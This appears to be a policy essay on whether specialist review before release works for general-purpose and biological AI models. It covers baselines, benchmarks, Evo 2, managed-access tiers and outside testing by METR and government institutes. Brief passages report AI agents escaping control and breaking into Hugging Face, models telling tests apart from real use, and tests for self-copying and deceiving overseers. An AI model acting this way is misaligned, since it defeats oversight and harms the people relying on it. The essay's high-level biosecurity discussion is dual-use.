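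The choice of baseline can decide whether a model looks safe. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes safety frameworks that let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could let the total risk grow exponentially. It especially opposes judging each open-weight release against the developer's previous one.

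These are faults in how companies use baselines, and a company could avoid them by always comparing its models with the world before AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends roughly this, that policymakers ask whether models create risks beyond those society is used to from earlier technologies, such as search engines. GovAI also considers marginal risk a sensible approach in general. European transport regulation has a similar principle, that a new system should be at least as good overall as what already exists.

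A fixed baseline would help a great deal, but the transport comparison also shows its limits. A new train can be compared with an old one because both carry passengers, whereas a general-purpose model needs separate baselines for harms such as phishing, biological weapons and forged documents. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no baseline without AI. Wang and colleagues add that catastrophic harms often have little or no history from which to estimate a probability.

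The baseline also changes as people adapt. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) recommends that estimates of marginal risk account for future defences, some of which may use the same models. Counting these defences can make a release look safer than a simple before-and-after comparison would, but only if they arrive in time.

### Measuring correct output

Wang and colleagues explain why evaluations of task-specific systems deserve some trust. They can have three properties:

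- **Targeted:** evaluators measure how well the system does the job that its developers trained it to do.
- **Well scoped:** evaluators can define the inputs that the system will receive and cover its intended uses.
- **Reproducible:** different evaluators with the same inputs, outputs and measures can get the same results.

CASP, the protein-prediction contest, comes close to the ideal on all three.

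Unlike AlphaFold, general-purpose models have no obvious target to test, so evaluators test broad abilities, usually with multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. Evaluators also cannot define the inputs, because users can type anything. A benchmark may contain thousands of questions without anyone knowing how much of real use it covers.

Evaluation results are harder to reproduce because they depend on how someone words the request or adapts the model. Wang and colleagues report that the same model can behave very differently on tasks that seem the same or similar. Two evaluators can therefore disagree even if neither has made a mistake.

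Testing a model on its own also leaves out the people and institutions around it, an error that Wang and colleagues call the "framing trap". Suppose a lawyer and a tenant ask a model for the same legal letter, and it cites a case that doesn't exist. The lawyer checks the citation and deletes it, while the tenant sends the letter to a court. An evaluator who sees only the letter can't tell how much harm it will do. Wang and colleagues make this criticism of S.B. 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have required developers to assess, before releasing a model, whether it could cause or enable critical harm.

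The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports them with a case in which error-prone models scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones. The difference in reliability became apparent only once people were using the models.

*MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to evaluate a system without knowing the correct answers. An organisation that wants to replace an existing process with AI can compare the two directly, which is useful when outcomes are delayed, expensive to check or unknowable. This works well for an insurer that already has a way of handling claims. But the model's developer has no such process to compare it with, because it sells the same model to insurers, schools and software companies. Each customer therefore has to apply the method itself, after the developer has released the model.

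The lack of an equivalent to CASP's scores for general-purpose models only partly weakens the case for applying AlphaFold's release procedure to them, because DeepMind could not determine from those scores whether AlphaFold was dangerous. Evaluators can also measure narrower things, such as how often a general-purpose model refuses a set of dangerous requests. Reviewers can learn something about misuse from those results, but very little about whether the model gives good advice.

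### Needing further skill and equipment

The AlphaFold 2 review relied heavily on the "many practical barriers" to causing harm with proteins. Griffin and colleagues added that people need scientific expertise to use narrow biological models effectively.

Wang and colleagues describe the barriers as part of a "risk chain". Someone who intends harm needs a biological idea, then data such as a genome, then a live organism, which they must grow, test and disperse. A lack of knowledge, money or physical access can stop them along the way. A general-purpose model mainly weakens the knowledge barrier, so the physical barriers probably remain. But Wang and colleagues also consider how AI might weaken the other barriers, by combining several stages into one, finding routes around controlled materials, or making the work faster and cheaper.

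Many other harms take only a few steps to carry out. A cloned voice can deceive someone as soon as they answer the phone. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 needed only computers and a network, not a laboratory.

A defender of the procedure would be partly right to reply that the barriers are highest where the potential harm is worst. Killing large numbers of people with a disease is still difficult, which is a good reason to treat biological risk separately. Many of the easier harms are smaller, and courts can deal with them afterwards. But a cyberattack on a hospital or a power grid could be both severe and easy to launch.

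Reviewers also have to check which barrier a safeguard relies on. Wang and colleagues contrast controls on hazardous materials with removing details from published biology papers. A model that can reconstruct the missing details defeats the second safeguard but not the first. As models improve, reviewers therefore need to reassess whether enough barriers remain.

### Reviewing the model that people use

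AlphaFold met this premise only in part. Experts reviewed AlphaFold 2, but they could not review the tools that others later built from its code.

General-purpose models change more often and in more ways than AlphaFold. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year, each combining many smaller adjustments. One update made the model sycophantic, and OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had looked beneficial individually may have caused this in combination. Customers can also fine-tune a model, give it new instructions or connect it to other software. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* concludes that evaluation has to cover the model as it is actually deployed, because evidence about one configuration may not apply to another.

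A model may behave differently after the review even if no one has changed it. Tse and colleagues report that the most advanced models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use.

The natural remedy is to review the model again whenever it changes. Tse and colleagues recommend setting explicit triggers for these reviews, and OpenAI decided after its rollback that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". A company that hosts its model could manage repeated reviews, although probably with a small standing team rather than a new consultation with 30 leading figures. The developer of an open-weight model can't see most of the changes, so it can't know when to call the experts back.

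### A panel for each catastrophe

The strongest reply to these objections is that a developer doesn't need to foresee everything. It can correct many harms after release, so the review before release only has to catch those that would be catastrophic and irreversible. The usual list of these is biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over the AI itself, which is short enough that a developer could appoint a panel of experts for each and let users, journalists and courts find the other harms.

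Companies already work in a similar way. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, reports that its members' safety frameworks typically focus on a narrow set of severe and irreversible risks. The frameworks set thresholds at which a company may pause deployment or development until it has adequate safeguards. OpenAI, for instance, checks whether its most advanced models could cause severe harm through cyberattacks or biological weapons.

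Wang and colleagues agree with more of this than one might expect. They generally want regulators to target uses and consequences, because technical properties such as the amount of computing power used in training are poor proxies for harm. But they accept rules aimed at the model itself when all three of these conditions hold:

- **Rules about uses are impractical.** Their example is nuclear safety, where the damage from a meltdown is so severe and lasting that regulators can't wait for it to happen.
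- **The risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology.** Sexual images of real people made without their consent meet this condition. A rule could require image generators to have filters that block them.
- **The benefits of the rule outweigh its harms.** Wang and colleagues cite the argument for banning facial recognition, and suggest that AI-assisted biological weapons may raise similar concerns.

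Biological weapons arguably meet all three. A panel of biologists would also have an established science, a record of past attacks and a baseline without AI for comparison. Cybersecurity specialists have plenty of past incidents to study. A panel on loss of control would have a harder job because it has no baseline and little history. It could learn from one real case, the escape of OpenAI's agents, but virologists have far more to work with.

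Even three excellent panels would leave important harms unexamined. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* separates deliberate misuse from malfunctions and from systemic risks, which arise from the widespread deployment of models as well as from their capabilities. A panel that studies only the model could easily miss a harm that depends on millions of people relying on it. The sycophantic update was also released when the safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on malicious users.

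OpenAI could undo that mistake, and the full rollback took about 24 hours. The short-list reply is therefore much stronger for hosted models, where a developer can correct what the panels miss, than for open weights. With either kind of model, a panel can give a good reason not to release it. If all three panels are satisfied, the developer has learned that the model is unlikely to cause those three catastrophes. This is a narrower finding than DeepMind's conclusion that AlphaFold 3 was safe to release.

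Three cases show how the premises work when a model doesn't fit neatly into either category.

### A chatbot connected to a protein-prediction tool

AlphaFold 3 needed an expert user and gave no advice in plain language, so Griffin and colleagues had good reasons to treat it differently from a chatbot. Both reasons are weaker when a chatbot operates AlphaFold for the user.

*Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026) found that most earlier assessments had examined chat models and biological models separately. The researchers tested 15 chat models on a protein-design exercise with potential for misuse, divided into one planning task and eight practical tasks. Each model tried every task ten times, and 11 specialists tried three of the tasks for comparison. Seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI refused every task.

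| Task | Human specialists | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the work | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Operating a design tool | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Choosing among designs from AlphaFold 3 results | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

*Average scores, where 1 is perfect. Source: Cai and colleagues.*

The two best models did better than the specialists at planning and at interpreting AlphaFold 3's results, although the specialists had time limits, including one hour for the plan. People who had used such tools before were still better than either model at the hands-on work.

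A model that can complete each step separately is not necessarily a reliable assistant. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model to get a perfect score at least once on each of the eight practical steps. Cai and colleagues suggest multiplying the success rates for each step to estimate the chance of completing the whole exercise, which gives about 3% for Gemini 3 Pro. They also installed the software in advance, supplied the correct results of earlier steps where needed, and did not make anything in a laboratory. The exercise shows that a chatbot can supply some of the missing expertise, but it doesn't show that a novice could make anything dangerous.

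*DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) tested newer models with and without biological tools. Its overall risk score rose from 0.359 when models answered in a single attempt to 0.475 when they could use the tools over several rounds. Claude Fable 5 gained the most, at 0.47. Models that started with low scores tended to gain more, and the tools helped much less when they did not measure the property the model was trying to improve. A low score for a model on its own is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe when combined with biological tools.

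Specialist review can still work here, because the relevant experts are easy to identify, but they have to examine the chatbot and the tool together. Griffin and colleagues recognised this in 2024, when they listed assessing whole suites of biotechnologies as future work. Joint review is difficult because one company may make the chatbot and another may make the tool, and a user may connect them without telling either company.

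### A general model later fine-tuned for biology

A developer might release a general-purpose model after a careful review, and a biology company might then train it further on genetic data. The company can do this without knowing how the developer built the original and without the developer's knowledge. Wang and colleagues still count the result as general-purpose because it keeps the broad abilities from its first training.

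The original review covered the model before it was fine-tuned. Fine-tuning may have added biological skill, and Tse and colleagues warn that it can also weaken a model's safety protections. Comparing the original model with others on the day of release is therefore not enough to determine how much harm the altered version might do.

The company knows it wants a model for biology, so it is better placed than the original developer to name the experts, choose a baseline and test the model on a bounded task. A second review could resemble DeepMind's quite closely, but it would also need to check whether the old safeguards still work, since users can still ask the model about other subjects.

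The second review happens only if someone arranges it. If the fine-tuning happens on the original developer's servers, the developer can require a review before it lets anyone use the new version. If the company has downloaded the weights, it alone decides whether to hold a review, and a malicious user would be unlikely to ask biosecurity experts for one.

### An image generator with millions of users

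An image generator has a single function, turning written descriptions into pictures, and its developer knows this in advance. If specialist review suited all narrow models, it should suit image generators.

Reviewers can infer little about the harm an image generator might cause from its function. AlphaFold predicts a structure that a biologist can check by experiment, but a request for a picture of a politician in a crowd has no single correct answer. People can use the same generator to illustrate a children's book or to fabricate evidence for a court. They need no training to use it, and the picture alone may be enough to cause harm.

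Sexual images of real people are the clearest example. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* treats fine-tuning models to make such images of specific people as a new risk. Wang and colleagues point out that the harm is immediate and can be done cheaply and on a large scale, which makes the images harder to detect and remove. People could already fake photographs by hand, but doing it convincingly took time and skill.

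Specialists would still be useful. Lawyers, police and people who support victims could have warned a developer about this abuse, and engineers could have built a filter. But Wang and colleagues admit that existing filters have not been totally successful, and people who hold the weights can try to remove the filters. Even with a warning about the general danger, the developer can only learn what millions of users will request by watching them.

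### Which premises fail

A premise fails completely if no amount of extra review before release could make it true, and partly if it holds for only some harms, uses or forms of release.

| Premise | Verdict for general-purpose models | What more review can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| The uses are known in advance | Fails outright | Experts can anticipate some uses, but users keep finding others |
| The relevant fields can be listed | Fails by degree | Separate panels can cover known severe harms |
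| A baseline exists | Fails by degree | A fixed baseline works for many kinds of misuse, but not for loss of control |
| Correct output can be measured | Fails outright for the model as a whole | Evaluators can measure performance in a particular use |
| Misuse needs skill and equipment | Fails by degree | Experts can check the barriers for each harm |
| The reviewed model stays the same | Fails by degree for hosted models, and outright for open weights | The developer can repeat the review of a hosted model before each change |

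The two premises about uses and correct output fail because the model is general-purpose, so a developer can't make them hold by choosing better experts. The other four depend partly on other factors. AlphaFold 2 was a narrow model, but its open release let others turn its code into something its reviewers had not examined. The image generator is also narrow, but almost anyone can misuse it. A developer deciding whether to copy DeepMind's procedure therefore has to consider who will use the model, who can alter it, and how many things it can do.

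## Narrow biological models that carry serious risk

DeepMind's advisers were reviewing a model that predicts the structure of proteins. Other biological AI models generate new proteins, drug molecules or whole genomes (the complete genetic material of an organism). These models are narrow because they work only in biology, but a skilled person could use some of them to cause serious harm. Specialist review should suit them well because the dangers fall within fields that specialists already know, but few developers of these models have reported carrying out such a review.

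### Predicting and designing

AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, whereas a design tool proposes molecules that might do what the user specifies, such as bind to a particular protein. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) gives the example of ESM3, a protein model that designed a working fluorescent protein whose sequence was only 58% identical to that of the closest known fluorescent protein.

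Designing a working protein is far from designing a dangerous organism. Chan and colleagues describe a hierarchy that runs from predicting structures, through designing proteins, genes and genomes, to producing a living organism and finally a hazardous one. Even an entirely new sequence can be harmless. A pathogen capable of causing a pandemic would need several further traits, such as the ability to spread between people.

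Griffin and colleagues were somewhat reassured that narrow biological models take expertise to use. That requirement helps protect against novices, but GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* warns that some tools could advance the scientific frontier and make deadlier attacks possible. The need for expertise is less reassuring for such tools, because expert attackers would gain the most from them.

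In 2022, researchers took a drug discovery model that normally steered away from toxic molecules and made it search for them instead. Chan and colleagues report that within hours it had listed tens of thousands of candidates, some already known and some new. The candidates existed only on a computer, and predicting that a molecule is toxic doesn't show that anyone could make it. But a review that considered only the model's intended purpose would have missed this use.

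### Evo 2

The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, released the genome model Evo 2 in February 2025 with the chipmaker Nvidia and several universities. Evo 2 learned by predicting the next letter in a DNA sequence, much as a language model learns from text. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), its training data contained 9.3 trillion DNA letters from more than 128,000 genomes. The model can write new DNA and predict the effects of mutations. For variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, it was over 90% accurate at telling potentially harmful mutations from benign ones.

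The developers left out viruses that infect humans and similar viruses that infect other animals, plants and fungi. Brian Hie, one of the senior authors, told Zimmer (2026) of The New York Times, "We just wanted to be extra careful." They also tested whether the exclusion worked. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, an account published a year after the release, reports that the model was worse at making predictions about human viruses. When red-teamers tried to make it generate proteins from dangerous viruses, the results were "effectively random". These were the developers' own tests, but anyone with the skill and computing power could repeat them on the open model.

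Evo 2's safety advisers were also its co-authors. Tina Hernandez-Boussard, a professor of medicine at Stanford University, and members of her laboratory helped the team develop and release the model responsibly. Jaspreet Pannu, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, was another co-author. Advisers inside a project can influence the choice of training data, which can't be changed by the time most outside reviewers see a model. But co-authors share the credit for a successful release, so their approval is not an independent check.

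Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins called the developers' caution commendable and told Zimmer that "they don't get any guidance from anywhere on what they should be doing".

Arc released Evo 2's training data, code and weights. The models had over 100,000 downloads from Hugging Face in their first year. Researchers have used them to study the genetics of Alzheimer's disease and of farm animals. One team compressed Evo 2 into a smaller model for studying how DNA folds, which cut time and memory use by a factor of 500. Such work would have been much harder through a restricted web service.

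Excluding the data makes misuse harder, but the open release limits what the exclusion can achieve. Chan and colleagues report later research showing that leaving out data is not enough on its own, because people who hold a model's weights can partly restore the missing ability.

### How many models have safeguards

Evo 2's developers took more precautions than most. In *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (2025), Villalobos and Atanasov described a survey by Epoch AI, a research organisation, of more than 360 biological models. Fewer than 3% had any safeguards. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Developers had documented safeguards for 3.2% of them and a pre-release risk assessment for 2.5%.

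Even these figures overstate how often developers of biological models use safeguards, because the larger survey also includes the most advanced general-purpose language models. Of those, 95% had safeguards, compared with only 1.4% of the rest, or fewer than 20 models. Epoch AI used language models to extract most of the information from published papers, then checked every reported safeguard by hand. Its figures could still be too low if some developers used safeguards without mentioning them.

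Many biological models pose little risk and need no safeguards, so a low percentage of models with safeguards is not alarming in itself. It matters more whether the riskiest models have them. RAND, a research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined this in their 2025 Global Risk Index, on which RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* builds. For the 2025 index, the two organisations identified 1,107 tools from 76 countries and assessed 57 of the most advanced in detail. According to Chan and colleagues, 61.5% of the tools they classified as potentially dangerous were fully open.

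That percentage is about 8 of 13 tools, so reclassifying one or two would change it noticeably. The index also found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how openly its developer had released it. This suggests that developers rarely consider the danger when deciding how to release a tool.

### What the tools can and cannot yet do

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, assessed biological AI models in 2025. National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) reached a different conclusion about each of three possible misuses:

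- Existing tools can design toxins, but the harm would probably be local and would not cause an epidemic.
- Tools may be able to predict specific features that make an existing pathogen more virulent, but they are limited by scarce data and the complexity of the biology.
- No available tool could design a virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one to do so.

In all three cases, someone would still have to make the toxin or pathogen, and AI does not necessarily make that easier. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* adds that people would have to synthesise and test a design to learn whether it has any value beyond the model's predictions. Automated laboratories may eventually make this work easier.

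The third finding is already slightly out of date. Arc and its collaborators have since used Evo 2 to design genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. They based the designs on a known bacteriophage with just 11 genes, and 16 of the 285 designs they tested produced working viruses. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues wrote that no published study had yet shown AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in the laboratory.

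The committee expected its findings to become outdated, so it recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which government agencies decide in advance what new data or abilities would prompt a closer look. For example, if researchers assemble a large dataset linking viral genomes to the spread of outbreaks, evaluators would check whether any models can predict transmissibility. Data provides an early warning because a model cannot learn such relationships without it. DeepMind could build AlphaFold only because biologists had spent decades collecting protein structures.

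Much of this assessment rests on expert judgement. The National Academies committee found a "distinct lack of empirical data" on the biosecurity risks of these tools.

### Voluntary promises, mandatory tests and controls on data

More than 100 people, many of them academic model developers, have signed Responsible AI x Biodesign, a set of voluntary commitments that nobody can enforce. They promised to evaluate their models for safety and security concerns before release, and to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. Epoch AI's survey suggests that such evaluations remain rare, although it covered all developers, not just those who signed.

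In *AI and biosecurity* (2024), Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues called the commitments a crucial first step but wanted governments to make evaluation mandatory for advanced biological models. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues later recommended that evaluators test for dangerous abilities, starting with those that could help cause a pandemic, rather than rely on lists of dangerous pathogens. Such lists are easy to follow, but biotechnologists increasingly combine parts of different organisms, so a model could be dangerous without involving anything on the list.

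One objection to this approach is that almost any advance in biology is "dual use", meaning people could use it for good or harm, so the label doesn't help a reviewer decide what to restrict. The National Academies committee warned that confusing what a tool can do with what its user intends could hinder valuable research. Pannu and colleagues partly answer the objection by focusing on pandemics, which leaves out most biology.

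In *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) propose five levels of control for the data that trains models, similar to the safety levels for biology laboratories. Most data would stay open. The strictest controls would apply to a small class of pathogen data that could give models dangerous abilities, and researchers could appeal against decisions. Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026) explain in *Scaling Laws* that the idea grew out of a meeting to mark 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists debated the safety of genetic engineering. More than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data after the anniversary meeting.

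Hernandez-Boussard and Pannu co-wrote the proposal to restrict access to data, which would extend the approach they took with Evo 2. Leaving data out of one model does little if anyone can download the same data and add it later. Restricting access would make that harder. It would also target what seems to limit these models most, since Epoch AI finds that progress depends more on data than on computing power. But controls on new data would not affect data that people have already published.

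It is unclear how much data such controls would have to cover. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security organisation, calls it an open question whether restricting data on human pathogens would be enough. Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026), in *The time window before biological AI spreads*, suggest that large collections of genomes from harmless organisms may also contribute to models' advanced abilities. If so, restricting only human pathogen data would miss some of the danger, but extending the controls to harmless organisms would burden a great deal of ordinary science.

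Restrictions could also slow the response to an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia writer who admires the proposal, raises this concern. Scientists need data on a new virus most urgently when its danger is least understood, so any workable system would need a fast route for emergencies. The National Academies committee also wants the United States to build large public datasets for training biological models. Building these datasets is compatible with restricting dangerous data only if the restricted class stays small.

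### How managed access works

Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, drew on interviews with developers, funders and biosecurity experts to set out how managed access could work for biological models. The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer gives the tool a risk level from 1 to 4. The level depends mainly on how much the tool could help someone create a dangerous agent. It rises if the developer used new experimental data, if the tool produces designs unlike anything in nature, or if it works across many organisms.
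2. The developer decides whether to share the full model or offer it through an API.
3. The developer checks the users. A low-risk tool might require only a working email address and an affiliation with a suitable institution. For riskier tools, the developer might also check identity documents and publications, and then the funding and plans for a specific project.
4. The developer oversees use, either by monitoring and screening requests to the API or, with a full model, mostly through a licence that limits further sharing.

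| Risk level | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4 (high) | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

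*Source: Carter and Butchello.*

Carter and Butchello's example of a level 1 model is one that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules, which is close to what AlphaFold 3 does. If AlphaFold 3 is also level 1, biosecurity alone would hardly justify DeepMind's restrictions on it, which fits the commercial explanation for them.

The framework's example of level 2 is a broad biological model whose outputs nobody has tested in a laboratory. Evo 2 was similar when Arc released it, so under the framework Arc would have checked who was downloading the weights. Laboratory validation can raise a tool's risk level, and the bacteriophage experiments later provided some validation for Evo 2. By then Arc could no longer withdraw the weights, so a developer whose tool may soon move up a level would do better to first release it through an API.

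A good API can also help biologists who lack the programming skill or the computers to run a large model. But scientists who want to reproduce a result or improve a method often need the full model, as the AlphaFold 3 dispute showed. Carter and Butchello accept peer review and reproducibility as legitimate reasons for access wherever possible.

### What it costs small laboratories

Universities produce most publicly documented biological models, and many of the groups that build them have no budget for running a service. Managed access requires servers, lawyers to draft licences, and staff to check users for as long as the tool is available. If a doctoral student runs the system, the laboratory may lose that person at graduation. US national laboratories told Carter and Butchello that they could manage all this, but some foreign scientists might hesitate to depend on a US government body.

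Publishing is also harder for cautious developers. Most journals and many funders expect scientists to share their data and tools openly, so these developers may have to negotiate an exception. They therefore do more work and may have fewer places to publish than a laboratory that simply uploads its weights.

The checks can be unfair to users too. A new institute in a poorer country may be harder to verify than a well-known university, even if its scientists are studying a local outbreak. Several of the experts interviewed wanted flexible criteria for this reason, and one wanted a person to make the decisions instead of an automated check.

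Carter and Butchello recommend that funders pay for hosting and shared platforms, so each laboratory doesn't have to build its own system. This would remove much of the cost, though somebody would still have to run the platforms for years. Even well-funded platforms might not keep a tool restricted. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) raises the possibility that general-purpose AI could help people replicate restricted tools or get around their safeguards.

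### What specialists can judge, and what they should keep secret

A specialist in biological weapons can judge which steps an attacker would find hardest and whether a model helps with them. Carter and Butchello think a good risk assessment needs this knowledge, along with an understanding of who the likely attackers are and what they can already do. Most members of the public don't have it, and they can't safely make up for that by experimenting with a model, because they might get something dangerous out of it.

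Outsiders can still check whether a tool performs as its developer claims. Chan and colleagues cite studies showing that the DNA Evo 2 generates lacks some of the large-scale organisation of real genomes. Outsiders can also ask whether the reviewers had a stake in the release, whether the developer turns away legitimate scientists, and whether a restriction protects the public or only the developer's profits. They can answer all these questions without hazardous biological information.

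Epoch AI removed information about safeguards from the public version of its database, presumably because a list of capable models without safeguards would help an attacker choose one. Researchers with a legitimate interest can request the information. This precaution seems reasonable, but it prevents other readers from checking the 3.2% figure themselves.

Companies that make DNA to order compare each order with known dangerous sequences. Researchers, including a team at Microsoft, tested whether AI-designed sequences could get past this check. They found a weakness and published the study in Science, but some of their data and tools could have helped people exploit it. Microsoft therefore arranged tiered access with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, so that only approved users can get this material.

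In computer security, someone who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker, waits for a fix and then publishes the details. Trump and colleagues point out that biology has no settled procedure like this for a danger discovered with an AI model. A software company can often patch a flaw quickly, but assessing a biological risk may take weeks or months, and the response may involve DNA suppliers, hospitals and public health agencies.

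One proposal is an "embargo window" between the discovery of a worrying ability and the model's wide release. During this period, the developer could restrict the model while independent auditors and the people responsible for defences examine it. The developer would have to state in advance what would end the embargo, such as a completed audit or an update to DNA screening. In return for temporary secrecy, it would publish the methods, the overall findings and what had changed as a result.

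Trump and colleagues worry that companies could use such an embargo to keep out competitors or avoid liability. They would grant early access based on role and competence, not only on connections to the developer or a government, and would include diagnostic laboratories and scientists in regions likely to suffer an outbreak.

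## Expert testing of general-purpose models before release

Developers of biological models rarely report any review before release, but the leading developers of general-purpose models now regularly have outsiders test theirs. The first reviewers mostly gave opinions about what might go wrong, whereas reviewers now run experiments. In 2026, test results led developers to restrict two major models and shelve a third.

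### GPT-2 and GPT-4

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a sentence into several paragraphs of plausible text. The company feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it released only the smallest version, with 124 million weights. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November.

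The delay gave outside researchers time to study the risks, and OpenAI summarised their work in *GPT-2: 1.5B release* (2019). Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible the model's text was. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the next largest model's 6.72. Specialists at the Middlebury Institute found that extremist groups could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI released the full model anyway, because it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

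That evidence came partly from watching how people used the smaller versions, so the staged release combined specialist review with public scrutiny. Waiting longer might have achieved little, because two graduate students had already published their own copy of the largest model in August, much as independent groups later copied AlphaFold 3.

OpenAI consulted more than 50 experts before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. DeepMind later reported consulting about as many during the whole development of AlphaFold. But DeepMind's experts considered models of molecules, while OpenAI's had to cover fields as different as cybersecurity, biological weapons and international security.

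Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI had experts try to make early versions of the model misbehave, then used their findings to train it to refuse more requests. The GPT-4 system card shows harmful answers from an early version next to the launch version's refusals.

The Alignment Research Center's evaluation team, which later became METR, was one of the groups that tested GPT-4. It examined whether the model could copy itself to other computers and acquire resources without human help, and found early versions ineffective at this. Before the release, OpenAI did not give the team access to the final version or let it fine-tune the model, both of which the team considered necessary for a reliable judgement.

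### Who tests models now

The UK government's AI Security Institute examines advanced models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Private groups do much of the testing that government institutes do not. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit organisation, OpenAI listed the testers of its model o3 as the British and American institutes, METR, Apollo Research (which studies whether models deceive their developers), and Pattern Labs (a security company). For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of how long the model could work alone, whether it would deceive its overseers, whether it could plan laboratory work, and how well it could attack computer systems.

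Government testers have found flaws that a developer could fix quickly. OpenAI reported in 2025 that the American centre had found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could have taken control of the session. OpenAI fixed the holes within one business day.

Outside testers usually get the model, or several versions of it, shortly before release. For o3, they received early versions as well as the final candidates, which was an improvement on the arrangement for GPT-4. But METR complained that it had relatively little time to test o3 and the smaller o4-mini, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that the models would have performed better with more effort from testers, so its scores may have understated their abilities.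 OpenAI rejected suggestions that it was compromising on safety.

Some reviews are independent of release dates. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company provided its most capable internal model, the model's unedited reasoning, and confidential information about how its staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one after the companies approved which confidential information it could disclose. It plans to repeat the exercise periodically.

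The American government's testing is harder to follow. In August, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House had completed a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models. More than a month later, the White House had still not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

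CAISSI has also stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Two former officials told the news agency that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political pressure could alter or mute the centre's findings, though others think closer ties to the president could bring it more money and attention.

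As with most specialist review, the developer decides, and none of these testers is known to have the power to delay a release.

### From expert opinion to experiments

DeepMind's advisers judged that AlphaFold 2 would not make it meaningfully easier to cause harm with proteins. They had good reasons, but nobody tested the judgement. With a chatbot, researchers can test a similar claim by giving the model to some people but not others and comparing what the two groups manage to do.

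In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use leading language models, while the other had only ordinary internet resources. Between June and August 2025, the participants attempted laboratory tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic code. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

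The main outcome was how many people completed the whole process. Four people (5.2%) succeeded in the group with language models, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance.

Results for the separate tasks were slightly more favourable to the models. The group with access to the models did better on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. That difference also fell just short of statistical significance.

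In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a language model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have reduced success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. Only nine people finished the whole process, so the trial could have detected only a very large effect on the main result.

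It was still much better evidence than a written test of biological knowledge. Language models did well on such tests by 2025, but they helped novices far less than one might have expected from the scores alone. Laboratory work takes manual skill and the ability to notice that something has gone wrong, which a written answer only partly supplies.

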